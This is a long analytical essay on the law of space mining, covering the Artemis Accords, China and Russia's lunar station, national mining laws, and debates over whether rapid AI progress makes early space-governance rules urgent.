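Signing the Accords can help a country take part in NASA's Moon programme. In March 2026 NASA invited all 61 countries that had then signed to the presentation of its Moon base plans, and more than 40 attended. Nine more countries had signed by mid-July. Mike Gold, who helped write the Accords at NASA and is now president of Redwire Space, told SpacePolicyOnline.com that NASA was "inviting every signatory to participate in Moon Base development". A small country can therefore sign mainly to get its engineers or scientists into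 the programme. That is a good reason to sign, but it reveals little about the country's view of mining.

The debate in Vienna confirms that signing the Accords does not imply agreement on mining law. Brazil signed in 2021 and still wants rules, preferably binding ones, that all states negotiate. Colombia signed in 2022 and warned this year of "de facto appropriation" by the strongest. Neither position is inconsistent with signing, because section 10 of the Accords anticipates multilateral rules. But the United States cannot fairly count either country as supporting its view that no further binding agreements are necessary.

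The growth in signatories still matters. Seventy-eight countries are about two-fifths of the UN's membership, and all of them have affirmed that extraction is not inherently appropriation. A later government in any of these countries would find it awkward to argue that mining is always illegal. But the commitments are political, so 78 of them create no more legal duty than the first eight did.

Jardine, in *Lunar Takes #2*, compares the number of signatories with the number of countries that have soft-landed on the Moon, which is only five. Of these, the United States, India and Japan have signed the Accords, while China and Russia have not.

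### The Chinese and Russian alternative

China and Russia lead the International Lunar Research Station (ILRS), a base they announced in 2021 and plan to build near the Moon's south pole by the mid-2030s. Their partners are Azerbaijan, Belarus, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand and Venezuela, for a total of thirteen countries.

The group has one-sixth as many members as the Accords, but that comparison overstates the American side's lead. China is the only country that has brought back samples from the Moon since 1976, in 2020 and 2024. It is also the state most likely to want the same lunar sites as the Accords' members, so leaving it out weakens any arrangement for sharing them.

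It is hard to judge how far the two groups disagree about mining, because details of the ILRS principles are not public, according to the Secure World Foundation, which tracks membership of both and is cited in *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*. China's conduct gives some indication of its position. Its space agency treats the lunar soil it has collected as China's to keep, study and lend, just as NASA treats the Apollo rocks. But governments collected both for science, and nobody has seriously objected to their keeping them. Selling lunar fuel at a profit is a different matter, and China has been more reserved about it than Russia.

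Countries can join both the Accords and the ILRS, as Senegal, Serbia and Thailand have. Gold called every ILRS partner that signs the Accords "a special victory". These three countries could pass practical information between the groups, though none can commit China to respecting a safety zone.

If an American and a Chinese operation come into conflict, Article IX still applies, because both states are parties to the Outer Space Treaty. The Accords reflect this by letting a signatory request consultations with any party to the treaty. Such talks may be difficult in practice, however, because since 2011 American law has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special permission. The supporters' case is therefore strong for coordination among partners but weak for relations between the United States and China, where a dispute over a site would be most dangerous.

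### Four mining laws

The Accords do not address ownership, so a company that wants title must rely on national law. The four laws have the same purpose but differ considerably in how much they require of a company.

The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 gives American citizens, including companies organised under American law, the right to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" space resources they obtain through commercial recovery. The right covers water and minerals but not living things, and companies must exercise it in line with the country's international obligations. In the same act, Congress disclaimed sovereignty over any celestial body.

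The act grants broad rights but provides for little supervision. It did not create a mining licence or name an agency to inspect mines. The Federal Aviation Administration reviews payloads before launch and other agencies license radio links and cameras, but these checks were designed for rockets and satellites. In August 2025 a presidential order told the Commerce Department to propose how to authorise activities that existing rules do not clearly cover. Critics of national licensing have a fair point here, since a launch review ends at launch and Article VI requires "continuing supervision".

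Luxembourg's 2017 law begins by stating that space resources can be owned, then sets detailed rules for companies that want to exploit them. An applicant must be one of several kinds of company and have its registered office in Luxembourg, though its shareholders may be foreign. It must show ministers that its finances and management are sound, assess the risks of its mission, and cover them with insurance or its own funds. Ministers supervise the mission and can withdraw the authorisation. The company is fully liable for damage, and anyone who operates without authorisation risks up to five years in prison.

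In 2019, the United Arab Emirates included mining in a general space law, which it has since revised. The 2019 law required a permit to explore for, extract or trade in space resources, and left the conditions to the cabinet. This lets the government adapt quickly, but it gives investors less certainty than a statute that spells out the terms.

Japan's 2021 law has the clearest account of how a company comes to own what it mines. A company that controls a spacecraft from Japan needs permission under the country's general space law, and its application must include a plan stating the purpose, period, place and method of any mining. The company owns material extracted according to the plan once it takes possession with the intention of owning it. The government publishes the main details of each permit unless doing so would unfairly harm the company. This lets other operators find out where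 a Japanese company plans to mine, which is also much of the purpose of a safety zone.

In its 2023 space policy, India promised private companies the right to own and sell the space resources they recover, in words close to the American act, but the policy does not have the force of a statute.

### Two companies at one deposit

None of the four laws gives a company exclusive rights to a deposit before it starts digging, although mining laws on Earth exist largely to decide who may dig where. The omission has a legal reason. On the American reading, a company owns a resource only once it has removed it, so a government that granted a company the sole right to an untouched deposit would come close to disposing of territory, which Article II forbids. National laws therefore cannot fully resolve conflicts between competing miners without weakening the legal argument they rest on.

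In 2015 Congress considered a partial answer, a House bill that would have let one company sue another for harmful interference. The court would have favoured whichever company was first in time, provided that its activity was reasonable and complied with international obligations. The final act left out this provision, which would have applied only to companies within American jurisdiction.

The outcome therefore depends on who the rival companies are. If both hold permits from Japan, the Japanese government can refuse the later application or attach conditions to it. If one is Japanese and the other is from Luxembourg, their governments can use the Accords to coordinate, but neither company's permit gives it any right against the other. If one is American and the other Chinese, their governments can rely only on Article IX. In all of these cases, the company that digs first keeps what it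 has dug, at least according to its own government.

The most serious limit of national mining laws is that they do not bind other states. A licence can protect a company's title at home, and states with similar laws will presumably recognise one another's titles, but Russia has no duty to do so. A company can also choose the country with the easiest terms. Supporters answer that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes the licensing state responsible for what the company does, which should deter careless licensing. That seems right for an expensive accident, but it is less convincing for a slow harm to everyone, such as the exhaustion of the best ice, because no single state is likely to face a claim for it.

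### What companies have licensed and sold

Despite this legislation, governments have granted very few permits. In 2016 the American company Moon Express obtained a favourable payload review for a private lunar landing, which it never attempted. In November 2022 Japan issued the first permit under its 2021 law to ispace, a Tokyo company that planned to collect lunar soil. Luxembourg reportedly authorised the company's European subsidiary under the 2017 law for a similar plan with a small rover. The Emirates do not appear to have licensed any mining.

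In 2020 NASA signed four contracts to buy lunar soil for a total of $25,001. Lunar Outpost bid $1, the two ispace companies $5,000 each and Masten Space Systems $15,000. None of the four seems to have delivered any soil. Masten went bankrupt in 2022. ispace's first lander crashed in April 2023, and its second, which carried a rover, crashed in June 2025. Lunar Outpost's rover reached the Moon in March 2025, but its lander tipped over and the rover never got out.

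In 1993, Sotheby's auctioned a few grains of lunar material from a Soviet mission for $442,500, and no government appears to have challenged the buyer's title. This supports the view that someone can own a piece of the Moon, but the grains came from a state's scientific mission, and their sale did not affect anyone's access to a deposit.

Private buyers have now signed larger contracts for future delivery. In September 2025 Bluefors, a Finnish maker of refrigerators for quantum computers, agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres of helium-3, a rare gas, each year from 2028 to 2037 from the American company Interlune. That much gas weighs little more than a kilogram, but Interlune would have to process over 100,000 tonnes of lunar soil a year to obtain it, assuming a concentration of ten parts per billion, which is plausible for the richer soils. Supplying this one customer in full would bring Interlune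 more than a tenth of the way to large-scale extraction. The Accords would not cover the sale because neither party is a government.

The argument that rules grow from practice has a gap. There are laws, a few permits and some purchase contracts, but nobody has yet operated a space mine to learn from. The diplomats in Vienna lack that experience too. The advantage of the national route is that when a company does start mining, its government can change the terms of the permit without asking 109 other governments.

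### The American declaration of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 President Trump restated the US position in grander terms in a proclamation, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (The White House, 2026). Its central sentence declares outer space to be "the province of all humans" and open to exploration, development, use and "a permanent presence by American citizens", provided that all of this is consistent with American law and the country's international obligations.

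The proclamation grants no licence and claims no territory. It also provides neither direction nor funding, as Smith (2026) noted in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*. Keith Cowing, a former NASA biologist who reproduced the text in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation* (2026), asked what it does that treaties have not already covered for decades. Legally, it adds almost nothing, since Article I of the Outer Space Treaty already makes exploration and use "the province of all mankind".

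A reader might still take the phrase to mean that humanity owns space jointly. Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told Smith that the phrase is consistent with the treaty and does not make space a global commons in the legal sense. The 2020 executive order also rejected the term "global commons". Canada took much the same view of the treaty's phrase in Vienna.

The words "permanent presence" could matter more in practice. Article II rules out appropriation by occupation, and the Accords address that concern by making safety zones temporary. The proclamation commits the United States to returning to the Moon by 2028 and laying the foundation for a lasting presence there. A safety zone around a permanent base would last as long as the base.

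## The case that AI will arrive before the rules

Supporters of the UN talks and supporters of national licensing both expect governments to correct the rules as mining grows. The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse think mining may grow too fast for that. Their colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle very fast AI progress, have developed the case further. It has five premises:

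1. AI could compress decades of technological progress into a few years.
2. Rapid expansion into space would then become feasible much sooner than space lawyers assume.
3. Whoever takes space resources first could gain a lasting advantage.
4. States will find it easier to agree before anyone knows who will lead.
5. The people negotiating space law today do not plan for any of this.

The conclusion is that work on the rules should start before transformative AI arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this preparation to insurance, because little is lost if AI disappoints and it is too late to start once the emergency has begun. The argument therefore requires only that the two forecasts at the top of the list have a serious chance of being right. MacAskill is more tentative about what to do, and warns in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that many of his proposals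 may turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

### Ten years of change between sessions

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what compressed progress would do to institutions by imagining the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon by mid-1929. Governments set up the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union within eight months. But people do not think or negotiate ten times faster, so for them it would be like living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

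The Legal Subcommittee meets once a year, in Vienna each spring. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does now, each gap between sessions would bring a decade's worth of progress at today's pace. The working group's six-year plan would span sixty years' worth, about as much as the world has seen since the Outer Space Treaty.

That tenfold speed is an average, and fields that depend on experiments would progress more slowly. Lunar mining is one such field, because engineers have to test how dust and cold affect a digger. AI could therefore transform mathematics and software years before anyone runs a large mine on the Moon.

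The case for rapid expansion into space needs its own evidence, and falling launch costs provide some. In *Space governance*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, Moorhouse writes that the price of launching a kilogram fell from about $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. SpaceX is aiming for about $10. At that price, putting a thousand tonnes of machinery into orbit would cost $10 million instead of $1.5 billion. Robots that could build more robots from lunar or asteroid material would reduce the amount that has to be launched.

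### What the first mover would gain

MacAskill estimates that control of the solar system's resources could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, because Earth intercepts only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The increase over current energy use would be even larger, since humanity uses energy equal to only about 0.01% of that sunlight. Energy use could double about thirteen times before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and another thirty times before it approached the Sun's whole output.

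MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the first mover's advantage with Russia's expansion. Russia's territory grew fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because Russia had better weapons than its neighbours. It lost that technological edge long ago but is still powerful, largely because of its land.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asks whether a country with 60% of world output would take more than 60% of the new resources in space. If not, expansion into space would leave the balance of power unchanged. Davidson considers a winner-takes-all race plausible but does not try to settle the question.

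He does show that a first mover could gain a lasting advantage even without such a race. Suppose the United States temporarily produces 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Other countries would catch up once there was little new technology left to discover. But if the United States had taken 90% of the solar system's resources by then, the others could copy every American machine and still have only a tenth of the energy and materials to run them.

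Whether a head start is decisive depends on how many doubling times it lasts. If two rivals start with equal equipment and grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays at 2 to the power of *n*, where *n* is the head start measured in doubling times. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double roughly once a year. At that rate, a one-year head start gives the leader twice as much as its rival, or two-thirds of the total when the resources run out. A five-year head start gives it 97%. If equipment doubled every month, a one-year head start would give it more than 99.9%.

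A latecomer can make up for a delay by starting with more equipment, so the outcome depends on how quickly rivals notice and how much they can launch. The United States has a large advantage in launch capacity. The notes to a November 2026 podcast with Davidson and Avi Parrack, in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, suggest that SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's total once its Starship rocket is flying. An early starter would also get scarce orbital slots and more chances to learn from failure.

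Davidson and Parrack also discuss whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" by stopping rivals from reaching space. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking American systems, or by striking launch sites. According to Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, filling orbits with debris looks like an unreliable way to block rivals, because better shielding would protect their rockets with a manageable increase in weight. The article leaves open whether there are more reliable ways to block them.

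People outside AI research also believe in a first-mover advantage. Delian Asparouhov founded Varda, a company that wants to make medicines in orbit. Semafor quoted him in June 2026 arguing that America should succeed economically in low Earth orbit before China does, because whoever succeeds there "basically wins the rest of the solar system". Someone who accepts this argument may decide to race instead of negotiating.

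There is better evidence that space could make an existing lead permanent than that it could create one. A permanent lead would still be serious because it would leave every other country with a fixed minority share.

### Three stages of competition

Forethought's website describes Jordan Stone as a visiting scholar who works on rapid AI progress and space governance. Stone divides the competition for humanity's long-term future into three stages. In the first, an actor could gain control of Earth through the most powerful AI or through machines that copy themselves. If nobody does, the competition moves to the solar system, where the prize is the Sun's energy. If nobody wins there either, the competition moves to the galaxy.

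Most of Stone's argument concerns the solar system, where the means of control would be a Dyson swarm, a vast fleet of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A swarm that caught only a thousandth of the Sun's light would collect about two million times as much as reaches Earth. Its builder would mine asteroids, make collectors from the material, and use the collectors' power to mine more. In the published model that Stone adapted, 99% of the mining happens in the last four years of a 31-year project, so a dangerous project could look like an ordinary mining business for most of that time.

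Stone also estimates that if one actor starts with $500 million and a rival reacts four years later, the rival would need about $40 billion to catch up. A large government could find that much money, but Stone doubts that anyone could build and launch the equipment in time. That doubt is weaker if a rich rival already has its own factories and rockets.

The galaxy matters least in this scheme, because launching a fleet of interstellar probes would take enormous amounts of energy. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could send probes sooner and stop others from sending theirs. Stone guesses that the first stage determines about 70% of the long-term future, the second about 30%, and the third almost nothing.

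Those numbers are subjective, but they imply a limit on what space law could achieve. If one country or company gains control of Earth through AI, it can ignore any treaty on asteroids. Rules for space matter mainly if several powers survive the arrival of advanced AI and keep competing. In that case, Stone expects the rules for Dyson swarms to grow out of those for asteroid mining, manufacturing in space and solar power. Stone argues that every step in building a swarm is currently legal.

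### Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that follow to a 20% chance of all of them. Both countries could therefore gain from promising in advance that the winner will share, but once one has won, it no longer has a reason to make that promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this opportunity a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing the rules of a society without knowing your own place in it.

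Whether the bargain appeals to a state depends on what it wants. On average, a guaranteed fifth and a one-in-five chance of everything yield the same amount. The guarantee is better only if each extra unit of resources is worth less than the one before. That is probably true for a government that wants prosperity, since a fifth of the solar system would make any country very rich, but it may not be for one that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival.

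When extra resources lose value in this way, even overconfident rivals can reach a deal. Suppose the United States puts its chance of winning at 90% and China puts its own at 40%. If each valued resources in proportion to its share, together they would demand at least 130% of the total. If the value to each rose with the square root of its share instead, the United States would accept 81% and China 16%, leaving 3% to bargain over.

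The winner must also keep the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such commitments credible would be very hard, though they hope AI could help verify and enforce them. Non-binding principles would offer little protection against a country that had just acquired overwhelming power.

Governments can already predict their future position in space better than in AI. A government that expects to control nearly all the world's launch capacity has less reason to share than one that is unsure of its position. But launch capacity is only part of the contest. Davidson and Parrack also consider a future in which China pulls ahead in industry on Earth while the United States leads in space. Each would then have something the other wanted, and according to the podcast notes, this could shape a "grand bargain" between them.

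Moorhouse also expects early agreement because governments care less about gains in the distant future, so they can give them up more easily as a sign of goodwill. He admits that it is not obvious that this happens in practice. The record is mixed. The space powers accepted a ban on appropriation in 1967, when mining was a distant prospect, but stayed out of the Moon Agreement twelve years later, when it still was.

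An article in The Space Review argues that the United States should build on the Artemis Accords and its own laws rather than seek a common bargain, because its rivals would never consent to a shared framework that respects freedom and innovation. "Never" seems too strong for China, which has offered compromise wording in Vienna. But if the article is right, early talks would fail for reasons unrelated to what each country knows about the future.

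MacAskill and Moorhouse also considered whether states could wait and let superintelligent advisers design the rules. They think treaties would still take years to negotiate, because the people and governments involved would not speed up much, and that rules made now could set lasting precedents. In March 2025 they expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. That now looks optimistic, since the UN talks are heading for non-binding principles at best.

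### Whether negotiators plan for AI

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill thinks that proposals for governing rapid expansion could prove popular if the relevant parties took them seriously. He writes that the parties don't, "presumably" because they consider such expansion "vanishingly unlikely within 10–30 years".

States' positions in Vienna fit the guess. Britain, the Netherlands and the United States would put off some of the harder questions until mining has developed further. The drafts' narrower definition of space resources also leaves out solar energy, the resource that matters most in the first-mover argument.

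None of this proves that negotiators have overlooked AI. A government could expect very fast growth and still oppose new rules because it hoped to benefit most. These positions also do not show whether any of the working group's drafts, or any state's written submission, mentions AI or fast growth. Finding out would require searching those documents, so MacAskill's claim remains plausible but unverified. Such forecasts would clearly fit within the working group's first task, which includes collecting information on technology.

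MacAskill would start by explaining the arguments about AI to experts in space law. There are few people to persuade. 80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, and fewer than five of them study its effects on the very long-term future.

He would also look for rules on small-scale mining that still work well at a much larger scale. Principle 2(E), the disputed sentence on extraction, is a useful test. Because it includes the word "inherently", states could accept mining a few tonnes of ice and still object to taking an entire asteroid. A rule that extraction is never appropriation would remove that option. MacAskill notes a similar problem of scale in the wording of the Outer Space Treaty, which refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies" as if the others were an afterthought, although they contain vastly more material.

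The Space Futures Initiative set out in 2022 to connect people who work on space with people who worry about the long-term future. Its directors, Madeleine Chang, Carson Ezell and Olaf Willner, planned a research agenda, discussion groups at Harvard and MIT, and support for academic projects on space technology, governance and ethics. They wanted to find forms of governance that could scale as activity in space grew.

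A reader doubted that space governance would matter before human-level AI arrived. Ezell largely agreed about specific regulations, but he expected the values of the leading space powers and parts of the governance framework to matter more afterwards. He also suggested using space to test methods for governing AI, since both may require major reform of existing institutions. His case for early work is more modest than MacAskill's because it does not depend on today's mining rules surviving.

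### What follows if a premise fails

The five premises rest on different kinds of evidence, and the argument changes in a different way if each is wrong.

| Premise | Kind of claim | If it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI compresses decades of progress into years | Forecast | Mining grows at the pace of ordinary engineering, and regular reviews of the rules may be enough |
| Rapid expansion into space follows soon after | Forecast | AI transforms Earth first, and states have longer to agree on space |
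| The first mover gains a lasting advantage | Forecast, plus a judgment about how rivals would respond | Latecomers can still obtain a fair share, so delay costs less, though rules on safety and interference remain useful |
| Agreement is easier before anyone knows who will lead | Judgment about bargaining | Early talks have no special advantage, and states could wait until they know what they are dividing |
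| Negotiators do not plan for fast growth | Claim about the present | Outside advocates have less to add, but the need for early rules remains |

The most troubling case is that the bargaining premise is wrong and the others are right. Expansion into space would then come quickly and give somebody a permanent lead, and states would never have a better chance to agree on rules than they have now, when they are already struggling to do so.

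## The case that there is time, or that early rules would not last

Critics of the case for haste disagree with one another as much as with Forethought. Some expect large-scale extraction to stay decades away however capable AI becomes. Others expect AI to make one state or company so strong that no rule agreed now would constrain it. Still others would leave the work to later negotiators, who will know more and have AI to help them. Any one of these views could be wrong without the others being wrong. Proof that mining will come soon, for example, would not show that an early rule would last.

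### Why mining could stay decades away

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world only as people found ways to use them. After a developer builds a more capable model, companies have to turn it into useful products, people have to learn to work with those products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. A better model may do little to speed up these later stages. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives air traffic control as an example of how slowly organisations and laws adapt, since it still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

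Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about AI's effects, so new feats by AI systems do not refute it. They expect slow change even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly and AI learns to improve itself, because many of the limits on the pace of change lie outside the AI. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades". He and Kapoor decline to forecast beyond that.

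Mining in space looks like an extreme case of the same problem, though neither essay is about space. The technology publisher O'Reilly compares AI with the car, which needed better roads and tyres, fuel networks and reshaped cities before a car economy could flourish. The Moon has none of the landing pads, power plants, spare parts or buyers that a mine there would need.

Engineers have very little experience extracting resources in space. All missions to the Moon have brought back less than 400 kilograms of rock and soil. A mine at the threshold for large-scale extraction would dig up that much in about twelve seconds. A NASA drill meant to look for ice near the lunar south pole never reached the ground because the lander carrying it and Lunar Outpost's rover tipped over. On Mars, a NASA experiment made 122 grams of oxygen from the thin atmosphere in sixteen runs over about two years.

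Better software cannot remove all the time that testing takes. A machine can reach the Moon in days, but the surest way to learn whether its bearings survive five years of dust is to run them there for five years. The delays are longer for asteroids. Japan's Hayabusa2 spacecraft took six years to bring back about five grams of asteroid, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx took seven years to bring back about 120 grams. An operator could correct software by radio, but a redesigned digger would need another trip.

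A mine also needs customers. If it processed a million tonnes of lunar soil a year and 5% of that was ice, roughly what NASA measured in one polar crater in 2009, it would produce 50,000 tonnes of water. There is no demand on the Moon for that much water. Solar power from space has a similar problem with price. Commenting on Bentham's Bulldog's *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane* (2025), a summary of Forethought's case, Yarrow Bouchard calculated that launching an ordinary solar panel would cost about $4,000 at $200 a kilogram, which is far below today's launch price. That is ten to thirty times what a rooftop panel costs in a shop. At the $10 a kilogram that SpaceX is aiming for, however, the launch would cost only $200.

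These arguments are persuasive about an economy like today's but less so about an industrial explosion, because many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come from people and institutions. A lunar mine has no workforce to retrain and no neighbours to win over, and a company that owned the rockets, the robots and the AI would need few outsiders to change their habits. An automated industry would also be its own customer, using the metal and power to build more of itself. The physical obstacles remain, so the forecast of slow mining depends mainly on hardware and testing.

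Even if those obstacles were overcome quickly, other governments would probably notice. One reader of Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future* likened today's research on space mining to a medieval blacksmith, and the self-replicating industry Stone imagines to a modern gigafactory. The reader thought a joint effort larger than the Apollo programme could close that gap sooner, but nobody could do it discreetly. Governments would have some warning, though not necessarily enough to conclude a treaty.

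### Rules that a much stronger state could ignore

If mining does come quickly, a rule helps only if the leading power still obeys it when doing so is against its interests. The Outer Space Treaty gives little assurance of that. Article XVI lets any party withdraw, without giving a reason, by notifying the depositary governments (the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia) in writing. The withdrawal takes effect one year after they receive the notice.

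No state has left the Outer Space Treaty, but governments have used the withdrawal clauses in other treaties. Saudi Arabia gave notice in January 2023 that it was leaving the Moon Agreement, six months after signing the Artemis Accords, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States accepted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's limits on missile defence for nearly thirty years, but in December 2001, when it wanted to build more than the treaty allowed, it gave six months' notice that it was withdrawing. A new treaty on mining would probably allow withdrawal too, since major powers are reluctant to join treaties they cannot leave.

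The year's notice required to leave the treaty gives some protection. At the pace Binder estimates, an automated economy would double only about once in that time, and the notice would alert every rival. But for the same reason, a state that planned to take the best resources might prefer to stay in the treaty. It could call its mine a free "use" of space under Article I and leave others to argue that it was appropriation.

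They could not get a binding ruling without the mining state's consent. The Outer Space Treaty provides for no court, inspectorate or penalties. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both sides accept its jurisdiction, and the United States, Russia and China have not accepted it in general. A 1972 convention on damage by space objects provides for a claims commission, but its awards are binding only if the parties have agreed to that. The convention would not help in any case, because using up the best ice does not damage anyone's property.

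Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, go further and argue that the treaty is already under more strain than it can bear. The two astronomers compare it with the League of Nations because it relies on the goodwill of its members. They point out that states increasingly make agreements outside it, and that the United States is yielding to its launch companies on the supervision that Article VI requires. They also expect the treaty to favour whoever arrives first, even if everyone obeys it. Later arrivals must avoid interfering with operations already under way, so a strong state could take the best sites by getting there early.

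Barentine and Venkatesan also raise the possibility that major powers have already put nuclear weapons in orbit, which Article IV forbids, but they admit this is speculative. Strain over Article IV is better documented in the UN Security Council, where Russia vetoed a resolution in April 2024 that would have reaffirmed the ban. The United States had earlier accused Russia of developing such a weapon. Russia denied this and said it remained committed to the treaty.

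The ban on claiming territory seems to have held up better. No government has claimed any part of the Moon in the 59 years since the treaty entered into force. This is limited evidence of the ban's strength, because a claim would have brought almost no benefit. Nobody knows how well the ban would hold once an asteroid was worth taking.

### What a breakable rule can still do

Barentine and Venkatesan still call the treaty "our best option to date", and one can accept their diagnosis and want more rules. Even a rule that nobody enforces can establish what counts as a breach. Without such a rule, each government has to decide for itself whether a rival's mine is a threat, and its allies may disagree. MacAskill and Moorhouse's hope that a clear violation would prompt other countries to step in depends on shared judgment about what counts as a violation.

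Other countries can put pressure on a state while it has only a few machines on an asteroid, because it still needs their trade and its satellites are vulnerable. They may be able to do very little once that state controls most of the world's industry. A rule that applied only to enormous operations would therefore take effect just when others had lost the power to enforce it. Anyone worried about a runaway leader should want limits, or at least reporting duties, that begin while the operation is small.

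A state that leaves a treaty is still bound by customary international law, which many lawyers think now includes the ban on national appropriation. If they are right, the ban would count against an outright claim to the Moon even by a state that had withdrawn. It would not settle the dispute over extraction, because there is no general practice on mining from which a custom could have grown.

Unlike a state, a company cannot use Article XVI to withdraw. Its government can revoke its licence, and courts can fine it or seize its factories on Earth. If governments write an international rule into their mining laws, police and courts can enforce it for as long as those governments remain stronger than the companies they license. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson finds it plausible but unlikely that one AI company could outgrow the rest of the world, partly because it would have to do so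 without its government intervening.

Early rules can also last through habit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of autonomous weapons, where the norms that states are setting now could affect how many drones they build later. If publishing mining plans and accepting visits became routine in space, officials and companies would have to decide to stop. Such habits would hinder a government that is drifting towards a breach, but probably not one that has decided to dominate everyone else.

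### Whether growth on Earth decides the matter first

Davidson gives a reason to give space law lower priority even if mining comes quickly. In a comment on Stone's post, he guessed that Earth has so much room for growth that one country could gain a decisive advantage without going to space. If so, he wrote, it is unclear how much competition for the solar system adds.

Davidson gives the mathematics behind this guess in his Forethought essay. If AI lets an economy turn its output into more workers, growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. In his illustration, output at time *t* is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. Suppose a group of countries starts with 60% of world output and does not trade with the rest. By the time the group's output has grown about 200-fold, the other countries' output has only tripled, and the group's share has risen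 to 99%. World output would then be about 120 times its present size. If energy use rose in proportion, it would equal little more than 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so this much growth could happen on Earth.

One country might not outgrow the world, however. The equation favours the larger side, so a country with less than half of world output could not outgrow the others if they traded among themselves. The United States has about a quarter, though Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take it above half. He sees the spread of technology as a bigger obstacle. American AI firms would earn most by selling their systems to countries that already have factories, and factories in Germany and elsewhere would then make the new robots. To outgrow the world, the leader would have to block such sales at great cost to its own companies. Davidson thinks that would take a large, well-coordinated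 effort, and he does not know whether any country would make it.

Stone answers that a country trailing on Earth might turn to space to overtake the leader, perhaps because it already had mines and factories there. Another reader found it hard to believe that anyone would get far ahead this way, since every country with self-replicating machines would start growing as fast as it could. Stone accepts that competition in the solar system may not matter very much, but does not think it is clear that what happens on Earth will decide everything.

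If Davidson's guess is right, the best thing to do about space is to prevent such dominance on Earth. If technology spreads as he tentatively expects, several powers will reach space together, and rules for sharing it will still matter. His comment therefore justifies spending more effort on AI than on space law, but not abandoning space law.

### Leaving the work to later negotiators

Bouchard's case for waiting starts from Forethought's own forecast. If advanced AI arrives in ten years and then compresses a century of progress into each decade, ten years of work on space governance before that date would take only one year afterwards. Bouchard doubts that space is too urgent to wait the extra year. If people could not trust the AI to help, Bouchard argues, that would be a fault in the AI, and they should work on that now instead.

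Later negotiators might also have better tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that exchange their governments' secrets, find a deal and then forget everything except its terms. They also imagine treaties enforced by automated systems, and armed forces whose software keeps them within agreed limits. Such a treaty would be much harder to break than anything COPUOS could write in 2027, so waiting might produce rules that last. MacAskill and Moorhouse are happy to postpone some other work too, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which they see little point in doing just before AI can do it far faster.

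Bouchard's arithmetic applies to research but not to treaty negotiations. An AI system could draft a good mining treaty in an afternoon, but, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, the governments that had to agree to it would not speed up nearly as much. The enforcement tools also depend on consent, because they can restrain the strongest state only if it agrees. It has more reason to agree while it is unsure of staying the strongest, so waiting could lose the chance to bargain. Even early talks may achieve little if, as 80,000 Hours expects, powerful countries and companies follow their existing interests in most cases.

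Replying to Bouchard under the article by Bentham's Bulldog, Stone argued that AI could speed up engineering without improving government. Leaders might distrust its advice, laws might bar it from diplomacy, or rival countries might each have an AI loyal only to that country. A few states or companies could already hold the best asteroids and lunar sites by the time good advice arrived, and the institutions of that time would have to deal with them.

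Bouchard replied that this argument applies to much more than space. If advanced AI locks in existing arrangements, it will also lock in dictatorships, class divisions and every company's market position, and nobody can fix all of that in ten years. For Bouchard, the sensible response would be to worry about the AI. This is a fair objection to treating space as a special emergency. But space differs from most of Bouchard's examples because hardly anyone owns anything there yet, and it is usually easier to agree how to divide something than to take it back from its owners.

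Waiting is also harder than it sounds, because the working group is due to finish its principles in 2027 and states are already passing mining laws. A government that wants to leave the large questions to wiser successors has to make sure nobody settles them by accident in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that expire, or that take effect only when an intelligence explosion starts or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They also suggest that states agree not to send settlement missions beyond the solar system, at least for a time, so that people can consider whether to send them with the help of better AI.

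Slow progress in AI might not favour waiting either. Stone thinks early rules matter even more if an intelligence explosion comes closer to 2060 than to 2030, because ordinary mining companies might have built a large industry in space by then. Whoever controlled that industry would have a head start when the machines began to multiply. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning would suggest that mining would also stay small until 2060, in which case Stone's argument would not apply.

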